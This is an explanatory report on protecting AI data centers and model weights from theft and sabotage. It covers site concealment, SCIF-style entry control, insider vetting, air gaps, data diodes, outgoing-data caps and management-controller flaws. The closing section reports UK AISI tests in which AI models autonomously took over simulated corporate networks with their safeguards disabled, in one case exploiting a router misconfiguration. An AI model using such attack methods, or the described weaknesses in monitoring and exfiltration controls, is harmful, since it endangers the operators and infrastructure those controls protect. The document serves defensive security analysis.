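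The developer may have more success hiding what a known building does. Epoch AI's researchers often can't tell which company rents a data center or how much of it that company uses. Their *Google Omaha* (2026) gives the site's computing power as 237 megawatts but lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, only as a speculative user. A saboteur who wants to delay a particular training run would have to learn which campus, and perhaps which hall, is running it.

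### The MX missile: many shelters or one hard site

The United States argued for years over hiding and hardening as it looked for a place to base the MX, a large land-based nuclear missile. Military planners feared that accurate Soviet warheads could destroy missiles in ordinary silos before anyone launched them.

In 1979 President Jimmy Carter chose a plan to hide 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah, with crews moving the missiles from time to time. The Soviet Union could easily have located every shelter, but it wouldn't have known which ones held missiles. To be sure of destroying them all, it would have had to attack all 4,600 shelters, or 23 for each missile. If a spy had learned where the missiles were, 200 warheads might have been enough, at least until the crews moved the missiles again. The plan needed so much land that people in both states opposed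 it, and President Ronald Reagan abandoned it.

In 1982, Reagan's administration proposed the opposite of hiding. Its Dense Pack plan would have placed very strong silos close together in a line, at a location the Soviet Union knew about. Only a nearly direct hit would destroy a silo, and the huge cloud of debris from the first explosion would wreck the warheads that came after it.

Critics replied that the Soviet Union could time its warheads to arrive within seconds of each other, before the cloud had formed. They also doubted that the silos were as strong as the military claimed. If the silos were weaker, one warhead could destroy several because they were so close together. The House of Representatives rejected the plan by 245 votes to 176, and the Air Force eventually put the MX in existing silos.

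Dense Pack shows a weakness in the comparison at the start of this section. A leak doesn't affect the known site's risk of 0.10, but that figure is an estimate of how well the defences work. If the engineers have overestimated the walls, or the attacker brings a new weapon, the risk can rise as suddenly as a hidden site's does after a leak. Nobody could test Dense Pack against a real nuclear attack, but the owner of a known AI site can at least hire people to test its doors and networks.

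A developer with several large data centers could copy the shelter plan by using checkpoints to move a training run between them, or by not revealing which one is running it. But the other sites must look equally busy, because an idle data center uses less power and gives off less heat. Cloud companies can do this fairly cheaply by filling the other sites with their customers' work.

### Decoys

A decoy gives the attacker a false target. Suppose a weak site stands among four perfect imitations and an attacker can strike only once. The chance of choosing the real site is 1 in 5, so the risk is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, the same as for the hidden site in the first example. An attacker who can strike five times can hit every site, so the risk returns to 0.9. Decoys therefore work best when each attack is expensive and are less useful against cheap drones.

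A convincing decoy of a large data center would be very expensive. Epoch's cost model allows about $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing power, of which about $12 billion pays for land, buildings and utility connections. At that rate, a complete 100-megawatt site without computers would cost about $1.2 billion. A builder could save money by putting up only a shell and some dummy fans, but a thermal camera would show that the building was cold unless the owner used electricity just to heat it. A decoy near homes or workplaces would also draw attacks towards people who have nothing to do with AI.

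Decoys inside a computer network are far cheaper. A defender can create false servers and files that look like model weights but contain nothing of value. An intruder who alters the false weights does not harm the real model. No authorized user has a reason to open the decoys, so any attempt strongly suggests an intrusion. Decoys are less useful against a recruited employee, who may know which files are real.

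## How is physical entry to the site controlled?

The SL5 draft standard contains a detailed plan for controlling who enters a site. Thiergart and colleagues took most of its physical security rules from those the US government applies to sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets those rules in Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). The plan is a target for AI developers, whose current best practices do not reach SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

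### From the fence to the rack

A supplier's technician who comes to replace a faulty server might pass a perimeter fence, then the building's entry check, then a controlled area around the protected rooms. These outer layers make it more likely that someone will notice an intruder before the intruder reaches anything valuable. ODNI's *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs* requires at least one such layer for SCIFs outside the United States, for example a fenced compound with a guarded gate. Inside the United States, *ICS 705-1*, the standard that puts the directive into practice, lets officials accept lighter walls and a slower response to alarms when a site has these layers.

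The building may contain both Red Zones and Black Zones. Any machine with a network path to protected information must be in a Red Zone. A Black Zone has no such path, so a reception area or an ordinary office can be one. The rule also applies away from the data center, so if researchers in San Francisco log in to the protected network, the room they work in must be a Red Zone too.

The technician enters the Red Zone through a mantrap, a small vestibule with two interlocking doors. The system verifies identity by more than one method, and sensors check for a second person, which makes it hard to slip in behind an employee or use a borrowed badge. Beyond the mantrap, the walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell, and pipes and ducts must not leave a gap in it. The only windows are those required by a safety code, and they can't open. Sensors cover every entry point, and motion detectors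 monitor the space inside. An escort accompanies the technician to the rack, and someone logs everything the technician does.

ODNI's standard wall is good at stopping eavesdroppers, but a person with power tools could soon get through it. The wall consists of three layers of plasterboard, each about 16 millimetres thick, on metal or wooden studs with soundproofing between the studs. ODNI asks for added steel mesh or plywood only where secrets stay out in the open and the site has no outer layers of security. Even a stronger wall may not hold for long. In 2007, robbers sawed through a reinforced wall at a Chicago data center belonging to the hosting company C I Host, attacked the night manager and took at least 20 servers. It was the fourth robbery there in about two years.

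Physical security depends heavily on how fast guards respond to an alarm. The SL5 draft allows them 15 minutes if the room uses closed storage and 5 minutes if it uses open storage. In closed storage, staff put documents, hard drives and other media into approved containers when they are not using them, according to NAVFAC (2022), the US Navy's engineering command. Staff cannot do this with running servers, so a hall of working accelerators seems to count as open storage, although a developer might argue that a locked rack is a container. ODNI also lets officials extend the response time to a maximum of 15 minutes where outer layers of security exist.

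Someone must then decide whether the finished room meets the standard. For a government room, *ICS 705-2* requires an accrediting official or a delegate to inspect it before first approving it. The SL5 draft assigns the decision to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. One reason to doubt it is that the person who signs works for a company that may be losing money every day the hall stays closed.

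ICD 705 was also written to protect secrets, and a room that does this well can still be easy to sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues say developers should choose which ICD 705 rules to apply based on whether they fear only theft of weights and keys or sabotage as well. They say SL5 may also need an updated version of the directive, with extra rules for AI data centers.

### Stray signals

Computers give off faint radio signals, and their power use varies with what they are computing. A spy can sometimes recover information from either. The US government calls the study and control of such leaks TEMPEST. The SL5 draft requires radio shielding around Red Zones, equipment that smooths the power supply, and a ban on wireless devices. Racks that process protected weights need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

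The figure for racks comes from a National Security Agency (NSA) specification that is separate from ICD 705. Builders sometimes confuse the two, according to In Compliance's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, and a room that meets ICD 705 may fall far short of the NSA specification. Ordinary data centers have even less protection, because the usual industry standards rarely require enough control of stray signals, as the Foundation for American Innovation found.

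These measures mainly prevent theft rather than tampering. The main exception is the ban on wireless devices, because a hidden radio could carry commands in as well as data out.

### Detection, delay and response

A barrier is useful only if it delays intruders, after the alarm, for longer than the guards take to arrive. Sandia National Laboratories, which does nuclear security research for the US government, has turned this rule into a method for evaluating guarded sites. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) counts the time staff take to check that the alarm is real as part of the response time. A site can fail because it detects the attacker too late, its barriers are too weak, or its guards are too slow.

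The time an intruder needs to cut through a thick wall matters only if someone notices the intrusion. For this reason, *PPS Design* (2025), a set of training slides from the National Nuclear Security Administration, lists "delay after detection" as a principle of barrier design.

In a hypothetical example of the method, a saboteur passes three sensors on the way to a rack they want to damage.

| Sensor | Chance of detecting the saboteur | Time the saboteur still needs |
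|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 12 minutes |
| Building door | 0.7 | 8 minutes |
| Red Zone door | 0.9 | 4 minutes |

If the sensors work independently, the chance that at least one detects the saboteur is one minus the chance that all of them fail. Only sensors that give the guards enough time go into the calculation:

P(timely detection) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × ...

| Guards arrive after | Sensors that are early enough | Chance of timely detection |
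|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | All three | 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.985 |
| 5 minutes | Fence and building door | 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85 |
| 10 minutes | Fence | 0.5 |
| 15 minutes | None | 0 |

The critical detection point is Sandia's term for the last sensor that raises an alarm early enough for responders to stop the saboteur. With a five-minute response, it is the building door. A perfect sensor on the Red Zone door would leave the probability of a timely alarm at 0.85, because an alarm there comes only four minutes before the saboteur finishes. A stronger rack that took two more minutes to damage would extend that to six minutes and raise the probability to 0.985.

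The 15-minute limit for closed storage would be useless on this route. It makes more sense for paper in a safe, because the safe takes time to open. An owner who uses a fence to justify a slower response should therefore check that the fence gives enough extra warning to make up for the delay.

Other things being equal, a thief is easier to stop than a saboteur. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter, 2007), part of a Sandia training course, explains that a saboteur only has to get in, while a thief also has to get out. Suppose a thief on the same route needs six extra minutes to remove some drives and leave. The alarm at the Red Zone door then comes ten minutes before the thief escapes, so guards who take five minutes to respond can arrive in time whichever of the three sensors raises the alarm. The site's chance of timely detection is 0.985 against the thief and 0.85 against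 the saboteur.

To stop a saboteur, the guards must arrive in time and then win. If they have a 0.85 chance of arriving in time and would then win eight times out of ten, their overall chance of stopping the saboteur is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Matter rates a whole site by its weakest route, so a poorly watched loading dock can give a site a low rating even if its front door is excellent. He also acknowledged that specialists no longer trusted multiplying these two probabilities when the first came from a simple route model. They preferred to simulate complete attacks or stage them with real people.

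The chance of detection is also easy to overestimate. A sensor has to detect the intruder, the signal has to reach the control room, and a guard there has to believe the alarm is real. A sensor that detects 95 per cent of intruders has an effective detection rate of only 57 per cent if guards dismiss 40 per cent of real alarms as false.

In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. Sensors raised the alarm, but the Energy Department's inspector general found that an important camera had been broken for months, that false alarms were common, and that guards inside the building mistook the activists' hammering for maintenance work. The activists only wanted to protest, but a saboteur could have done serious damage in the same time. Y-12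 had armed guards and far more experience with physical security than any AI company.

Owners can learn how well their guards perform only by testing them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes that US government teams attack important AI systems every three months, using break-ins and insiders' passwords as well as hacking. The SL5 team is also building mock data centers with AI developers, according to MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of its researchers.

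### The employee who already has a badge

The calculation above assumes that the intruder is a stranger rather than an employee whose badge opens the doors. Matter describes insiders as formidable because they combine knowledge of the site with access and authority. Some insiders do the damage themselves, and others only give an outsider information, such as when the guards change.

Outsiders do try to buy this kind of help. In 2020 a Russian citizen, Egor Kriuchkov, offered an employee of Tesla's Nevada factory $1 million to put malicious software on the company's network. On RAND's scale of attackers, that is the whole budget of a crime syndicate, but only a thousandth of what the strongest attackers could spend. The plot failed because the employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and Kriuchkov pleaded guilty the following year. A company can't assume that every employee would report such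 an offer.

A case at Google shows the weakness of relying on badges. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former engineer there, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers. Prosecutors said a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make Ding appear to be at work while he was in China. A mantrap that also checked faces or fingerprints would probably have stopped the colleague, but not the theft, because Ding had legitimate access to the files.

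In August 2014, someone drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine of the Doel 4 nuclear reactor in Belgium. This badly damaged the turbine and kept the reactor shut for more than four months. Investigators suspected an insider, but no court has convicted anyone. The turbine was outside the nuclear part of the plant. An AI site's pumps and transformers may likewise be outside the Red Zone, because the SL5 draft draws that boundary around information. Someone working alone with that equipment could stop the computers inside the zone without touching them.

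### Five tiers and two people

The SL5 draft sorts every job in the company into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by how much damage the holder could do. eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* lists the American government's three levels for national security posts, which leave out ordinary jobs.

| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations added at this level |
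|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background form, periodic criminal record checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks and closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and references | Give notice of travel, accept dual authorization |
| SenL-5 | Same interviews, intensive monitoring of work on protected systems | Special rules for custodians of weights, restrictions after leaving |

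The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Repeat checks matter because an honest employee can later fall into debt, or a foreign state can threaten their family. Between checks, a team of security, legal and personnel staff looks for warning signs and can suspend someone's access.

People at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, but they may not be there alone. This rule, called two-person integrity, is also used at nuclear weapons sites, as described in the earlier section on military practice. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and the supplier's technician, needs a SenL-5 escort at all times.

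Dual authorization applies the same idea to commands. Two people must approve a critical operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. An attacker who has recruited one administrator still can't replace the weights without deceiving, coercing or recruiting a second person.

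Pairs can still conspire, so NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the people who hold dual authorization duties, since partners who rarely work together have less chance to build trust. But if a foreign state has recruited two custodians, rotation makes it more likely that they will eventually serve together. Suppose a site has 20 custodians and a state controls two. If the company assigns permanent pairs at random, the chance that those two are partners is 1 in 19, or about 5 per cent. If it instead draws one new pair at random for each of 250 working days, the chance that the two serve together at least once is about 73 per cent. With permanent pairs, however, a recruiter who has won over one custodian knows exactly whom to approach next. A company could reduce both risks by keeping the rota secret until the start of each shift.

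### Can companies vet their own staff?

Thiergart and colleagues call their five tiers the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, but they doubt it is strong enough. Applicants fill in a form modelled on the government's SF-86, and the company checks the answers against sources it can lawfully consult. It can't search intelligence files to see whether an applicant's business partner works for a foreign spy agency. Lying on the SF-86 is a federal crime, while someone who lies to a private employer usually risks only the job.

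Nevo wants American cybersecurity and counterintelligence agencies to develop a screening process for AI staff. He accepts that this may require exemptions from employment law and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. The comparison is a good one because private companies run most American nuclear plants, yet federal rules require them to screen workers who have unescorted access, including with FBI criminal record checks.

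Companies could instead start now with the powers they have. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, an undated web page that seems to be a later revision of the draft, describes both options. A formal partnership with the government would give the strongest assurance but might need new legislation. Companies could adopt the five tiers without waiting for the government, though they would benefit greatly from any information it chose to share.

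Government vetting has also failed to catch spies. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI both held high clearances while they spied for Moscow, Hanssen on and off for about two decades. Clearances also normally require American citizenship, which many AI researchers don't have, and the draft leaves open how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard.

The case for government help is strong when a foreign state may have planted a candidate, because the evidence is likely to be in files that companies can't see. It is weaker for employees who are bribed or blackmailed years after a clean background check, where two-person rules and a safe way to report threats are likely to help more. Nevo recommends clear procedures for AI staff to contact government agencies when someone threatens them, and possibly special protection for the few people who could single-handedly undermine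 a system's security.

### The cost to privacy and speed

Staff at the higher levels would have to tell their employer about foreign friends and travel plans, and accept some restrictions even after they leave the job. Some of the monitoring may be illegal in some places. Thiergart and colleagues single out California's privacy and background check laws and Illinois's biometric data law, which affects any door that reads fingerprints or faces.

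NIST recommends using personnel records to look for warning signs such as a pattern of disgruntled behaviour, but cautions that this raises serious privacy concerns. A security team could also mistake an employee who keeps complaining that a model is unsafe for a threat, and colleagues who see that employee come under suspicion may decide not to report safety problems themselves.

The two-person rule also takes up a lot of staff time. If a large hall needed ten two-hour repair visits a day from outside technicians, with two custodians present throughout, those visits alone would take 40 hours of custodians' time a day, or five eight-hour shifts. The rule could also be dangerous in an emergency, and NIST warns organizations to consider what happens when safety requires someone to act at once.

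These rules might affect researchers most. Every place from which they can reach the protected network must be a Red Zone, and only SenL-5 staff may be in a Red Zone without an escort. Taken literally, the draft would require a company to put every researcher who uses that network through its most intrusive vetting or give them a permanent escort. Approving more people at the top level gives someone recruiting insiders more chances to find one who will cooperate. The later web page refers to unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, a much smaller area, so the task force may have decided to narrow the rule.

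## How can the network be closed while the model is still used?

A saboteur who comes in over the network bypasses the guards, the mantrap and the two-person rule. Disconnecting the model would keep that saboteur out but leave the model useless, so designers have to decide who may use it, from where and how quickly, and their decisions differ a great deal.

### A cloud service behind a gateway

Most people reach a large model over the internet, through the gateway in the access zone. The gateway checks the customer's account before it passes a request to the servers that hold the weights. Engineers log in from elsewhere to update the software and read the logs.

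The gateway can block unauthorized users, but it has to accept text from every customer, and like any software it can have flaws. Guo and Tomlinson note that the gateway in an AI data center has to do much more than its equivalent in a supercomputer. Some AI systems look up documents in company files or live databases before they answer. AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, also exchange data with outside systems. An attacker can therefore leave a harmful document where the system will find it, without ever contacting the gateway.

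### The SL5 draft's air gap

The SL5 draft puts training, research and the developer's own use of the model on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks, including the internet. This network can cover several buildings, even in different cities.

Researchers use the model from workstations in a Red Zone. Their requests travel over the internal network to a Weight Enclave, which runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid digital signature, but any machine can check it, so the enclave can reject a program that somebody altered after approval. Nobody may write and run code interactively in the enclave. The model's answers leave through hardware that caps the rate of outgoing data. Experiments written by the model run outside the enclave, in a confined environment with few privileges. Thiergart and colleagues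 allow these experiments to run without prior human review because reviewing every program would slow research.

Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryptors made by different companies. The second encrypts the first's output, so a spy on the cable has to defeat both. If, for illustration, an attacker had a 5 per cent chance of knowing a usable flaw in each, the chance of knowing one in both would be 0.25 per cent, provided the two products didn't share a faulty component. This encryption also reveals altered messages, but it can't prevent someone from cutting the cable. Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone must also run through hardened, alarmed conduit, which the rules for SCIFs require only for unencrypted traffic.

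Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether even several encryptors can protect a long-distance link against the strongest states. In the draft, each Weight Enclave has to fit inside one facility, and no two enclaves may connect directly. Transfers too big for the outgoing limit have to travel on encrypted drives. Driving 100 terabytes to a site five hours away averages about 44 gigabits per second, but nothing arrives for five hours, and chips that share a training run normally exchange results every few seconds or faster. The draft offers one speculative solution, which is to train in a way that lets sites exchange updates once a day by courier.

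The draft resolves the conflict between security and use mainly by excluding customers. Thiergart and colleagues reason that a developer close to automating AI research will gain more from using its model internally than from selling access. A developer that wants to do both must put a second copy of the weights on a more exposed service, which a thief would target instead. A saboteur trying to disrupt the internal research would gain much less from reaching that copy, so the air gap remains useful against tampering even when it does little to prevent theft.

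### RAND's sealed inference center

RAND's August 2026 design accepts requests from outside but gives up most of a data center's flexibility. It runs models trained elsewhere. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, or realms, with data diodes between them. A data diode is a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. A typical one has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. The sensor cannot emit light, so no software error can send data back through the fibre.

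Protocols, the rules for exchanging messages, govern what crosses from one realm to another. RAND wants them formally verified, which means engineers prove mathematically that a protocol does what its specification requires. Ordinary testing can only show that it worked in the cases tested. But even a verified protocol will deliver a harmful message if the specification permits it.

The following route illustrates how such parts can fit together, though RAND's own arrangement may differ:

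1. A machine outside the protected realms receives the user's request and puts it into a fixed format, such as plain text of limited length.
2. An inward diode carries it across. The sender gets no reply over this link, not even a confirmation that the message arrived.
3. A checking device discards anything that doesn't match the format and passes the rest to the machines that hold the weights.
4. The model's answer goes through a second check and leaves by a separate, outward diode.

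The two diodes still form a loop, since a question goes in and an answer comes out. But an intruder can't open an ordinary remote session, because the usual internet protocols need traffic in both directions on the same link. The intruder can only send messages and wait for answers, both in the permitted format.

RAND accepts that the design's operational constraints make it unsuitable for general use, and recommends the centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides by a RAND researcher and a security consultant, describes a design exercise with a similar result. Its data center has no networking and few people on site, accepts only restricted physical inputs, and provides an intermittent service for users who can tolerate delay. Comer and Young concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose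 data center could improve security only to a limited extent. An intermittent service might suit an analyst with a week's worth of documents to read, but would be too slow for an ambulance dispatcher.

| | Cloud service | SL5 draft | RAND's inference center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Customers on the internet | Staff in Red Zones | Selected high-security users |
| Link to the outside | Always on | No network link | Limited, with one-way links inside |
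| Software changes | Frequent | Signed code only in enclaves, more freedom outside them | Fixed |
| Trains new models | Often | Yes | No |
| Ways in that remain | Gateway, remote logins, fetched documents | Carried media, incoming data, recruited staff | Requests, deliveries, recruited staff |

### What a limit on outgoing data can do

The cap on data leaving a Weight Enclave relies on simple arithmetic. The time a transfer takes is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link:

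Time = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

| What leaves or enters | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte of weights | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabyte of research notes | 8 seconds | 0.008 seconds |
| A 10-kilobyte command | 0.08 seconds | 0.00008 seconds |

At the slower speed of 1 megabit per second, a thief using the whole link needs three months to copy one terabyte, so the owner has that long to notice. If legitimate traffic fills 99 per cent of the link, the thief needs about 25 years. A thief who accepts a less precise copy at a quarter of the size needs only 23 days with the whole link. Thiergart and colleagues describe the cap as a hard limit that works even if other protections fail and nobody detects the attempt. However, the owner still has to detect the theft eventually, because the link can carry nearly four terabytes in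 a year.

The cap also limits how many people can use the model. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a link of 1 megabit per second can carry about 31,000 tokens per second. That could serve a research department of about 600 people, each receiving 50 tokens per second. A link of 1 gigabit per second could serve 600,000 people at once, but a thief could use it to copy the weights in an afternoon. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save capacity, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from an answer before it leaves the enclave. They acknowledge that the cap depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs people need. It does little to protect research secrets, which can fit in a short document.

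A compromised machine can also send information without adding any data, for instance by varying the pauses between messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) specifies a gateway that would remove such timing signals and anything hidden in the technical headers of messages. It also proposes devices on every cable that compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of all data entering or leaving. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the hash. The scheme is meant to catch an operator who runs undisclosed work, but an owner investigating sabotage could use the same record to find out exactly which messages came in before the damage.

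The SL5 draft's cap does little against tampering because it covers only outgoing data. A cap on incoming data low enough to stop a harmful 10-kilobyte command would also stop useful commands, so the owner has to control what may enter.

### Which way should a one-way link point?

Military networks often use diodes that point inward, which protect secrets by letting data in but not out. *vCDS*, by Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues, is a design for moving data between networks with different levels of secrecy. It gives the example of a less secret network that may send data to a more secret one but receive none back. Nuclear power plants commonly point their diodes outward to protect the machines behind them from commands, so engineers in the office can read the reactor's instruments but can't send it instructions.

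Daughety and colleagues base their design on the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of rules from the 1970s. A user may read files at or below their own secrecy level and create files only at or above it, so information can never move to a lower level. These rules keep data confidential even if its integrity fails. In 1977 Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation published a model that reverses the rules so that less trustworthy data can never influence more trustworthy data. An AI model's weights are among the most secret data on the site and also among the data the owner most needs to trust. An owner who applied both sets of rules strictly would therefore have to block all data from entering or leaving.

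Every usable design therefore makes exceptions, and the site's security depends on how narrow they are. Defence agencies use devices called guards, which examine each message and delete or change whatever the rules forbid. Simple formats are much easier to check. A very short program can confirm that a request contains only plain text and is under 10,000 characters. An office document can contain images, links and small programs, so the guard needs complicated software to read it, and an attacker may find a flaw in that software.

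High-quality guards are hard to buy. NIST's catalogue of security controls, on which the SL5 draft builds, states that ordinary commercial products generally lack the capabilities of such guards. Daughety and colleagues add that US defence and intelligence agencies run most of these systems, and that outsiders can't verify them. They also warn that passing very large data sets through a single checkpoint can make a system too slow to use. This is a bigger problem for training, which takes in enormous data sets, than for inference, where a request may be only a few paragraphs long.

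The owner can also limit which commands the machines accept from outside. If the only permitted command is "answer this text", an outsider can't delete a file or install a program unless the code that handles the text has a flaw. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes building this restriction into the chip. Its accelerator would perform only the operations that inference needs and would have no general-purpose commands that someone could use to copy the weights. If the chip also had no command for changing the weights, an intruder who reached it over the network couldn't alter the model. Loading the weights would then require a separate, well-guarded method.

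Even with these measures, a guard can't tell whether a well-formed message is malicious. This is less serious in a sealed inference center, where a malicious question normally affects only its own answer, than at a training site, where a malicious document can change the model itself. Data entering a training site therefore needs screening for content as well as format.

In *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, Srinivasan and Vasu (2026) avoid the outward link by putting the user next to the model. Each terminal runs its own model and receives data from a broadcast or through a diode, with no network path back. An intruder can't use the network to get the model out, but anyone who corrupts the broadcast can reach every terminal at once. Each terminal also holds a copy of the weights, which a thief might physically carry away. They support their claims with a formal argument, and parts of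 the design are covered by a patent application, so an independent test would be valuable.

### The computer that manages the server

A typical server contains a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. It has its own processor and often its own network port, and it keeps running when the server is switched off, as long as the power supply is live. Administrators use it to restart a crashed machine, update firmware or reinstall the operating system without walking to the rack. Remote control saves a lot of work in a building with tens of thousands of servers, some of which fail every day.

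Someone who takes over the controller gets the same powers and can work below the operating system, where most security software can't monitor activity. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described malicious code that ran in the management controllers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers and repeatedly wiped the servers' disks. When administrators tried to update the controller's firmware, the code blocked the update but reported that the update had succeeded.

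A flaw in one controller product can affect many manufacturers. In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a way to bypass the login in MegaRAC, management software that several large server makers use. The flaw had the highest possible severity score. Three months later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of those that attackers were exploiting. Guo and Tomlinson include these controllers among the threats to AI data centers.

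CISA and the NSA advised organizations in 2023 to put the controllers on an isolated part of the network. A careful owner would go further and give the controllers their own cables and switches, with no route from the gateway, the inference servers or the office network. Administrators would reach them only from dedicated workstations that have no email or web browser. The owner can also use attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed report of the code it is running, although a compromised controller's report about itself is unreliable.

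Separation moves the danger to the administrators' workstations, and a recruited administrator can still do a lot of damage. Removing remote management would mean sending people into the data hall whenever a server crashed, and they might be recruited too. The kind of center RAND describes could leave some broken servers off until the next scheduled visit. A developer would find this much harder to accept during a training run, because one failed machine can halt the whole job.

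### Stuxnet and the air gap

Stuxnet was a malicious program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. The plant's control systems had no connection to the internet, and the program was carried in on portable devices, probably USB drives or an engineer's laptop. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility.

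The security company Symantec traced the Stuxnet infections it studied to five organizations in Iran. The attackers apparently expected people who worked with those organizations to carry the program into the plant. Journalists reported in 2019 that Dutch intelligence had recruited an engineer who helped get it there. In the plant, Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. Enrichment continued, and experts still disagree about how much time Iran lost.

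Stuxnet's developers couldn't count on reaching the program once it was inside the plant, so they built the sabotage instructions into it. It needed no outgoing link, so a cap on outgoing data would have made no difference. The whole program was about 500 kilobytes, which would take four seconds to send at 1 megabit per second.

Parts of Stuxnet also carried valid digital signatures. The attackers had obtained signing keys from two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, so Windows computers accepted the files as genuine. A rule that allows only signed code therefore depends on keeping the signing keys secure. The SL5 draft has an advantage here because a Weight Enclave can require the developer's own signature instead of trusting hundreds of outside companies. But a developer could still unknowingly sign a program that an attacker had already tampered with.

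Daughety and colleagues mention that operators of physically separate networks often use removable devices to move data between them, and the SL5 draft requires encrypted drives for its largest transfers. Encryption prevents a courier from reading the drive or secretly changing its contents, but it doesn't help if the files were already malicious when somebody copied them. An air gap still greatly reduces how often anything can enter the network, and each transfer can be slow enough for two people to inspect the drive and record what is on it.

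### How far AI has strengthened outside attackers

Stuxnet required a well-funded team with rare skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been measuring how much of this kind of work AI can do alone by having models attempt entire attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges.

In AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones", a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and averaged 22 steps. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. The newer version was also the first model to complete "Cooling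 Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Data centers depend on similar systems for power and cooling.

AISI concluded in April that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had a way in. However, the test ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

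AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate login domains for its company, management and research systems. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, and the range has no deliberately planted attack route. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took administrative control of the research domain in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

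GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, though The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours, perhaps for the fastest run. The median run cost $168, which is within the $1,000 budget of an amateur on RAND's scale. The scale is based on the assumption that rare skill is expensive, which looks much weaker now. But an amateur can't yet simply buy this attack, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with one.

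Zero Energy also had no security team watching the alarms, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion, though its computers ran automated protection software. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The network was also small, some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked recent security updates. AISI still considers the results a minimum because more money or human help could make the models more successful.

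Another of AISI's caveats is that a mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the range, so they could reach the protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. Experts made this mistake despite spending five months designing, building and securing the range. This is a good argument for diodes, because a settings error can't reverse the direction in which they pass data.

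The models also started with a network connection to the target and could try something, see what happened and try again. An air gap would deny them that connection. If the center answered in batches, they could attack it only through its message format, and slowly. If an attack needed 1,000 exchanges (an invented figure) and each took an hour, it would last about 42 days instead of 15 hours, giving the security team far longer to notice it.

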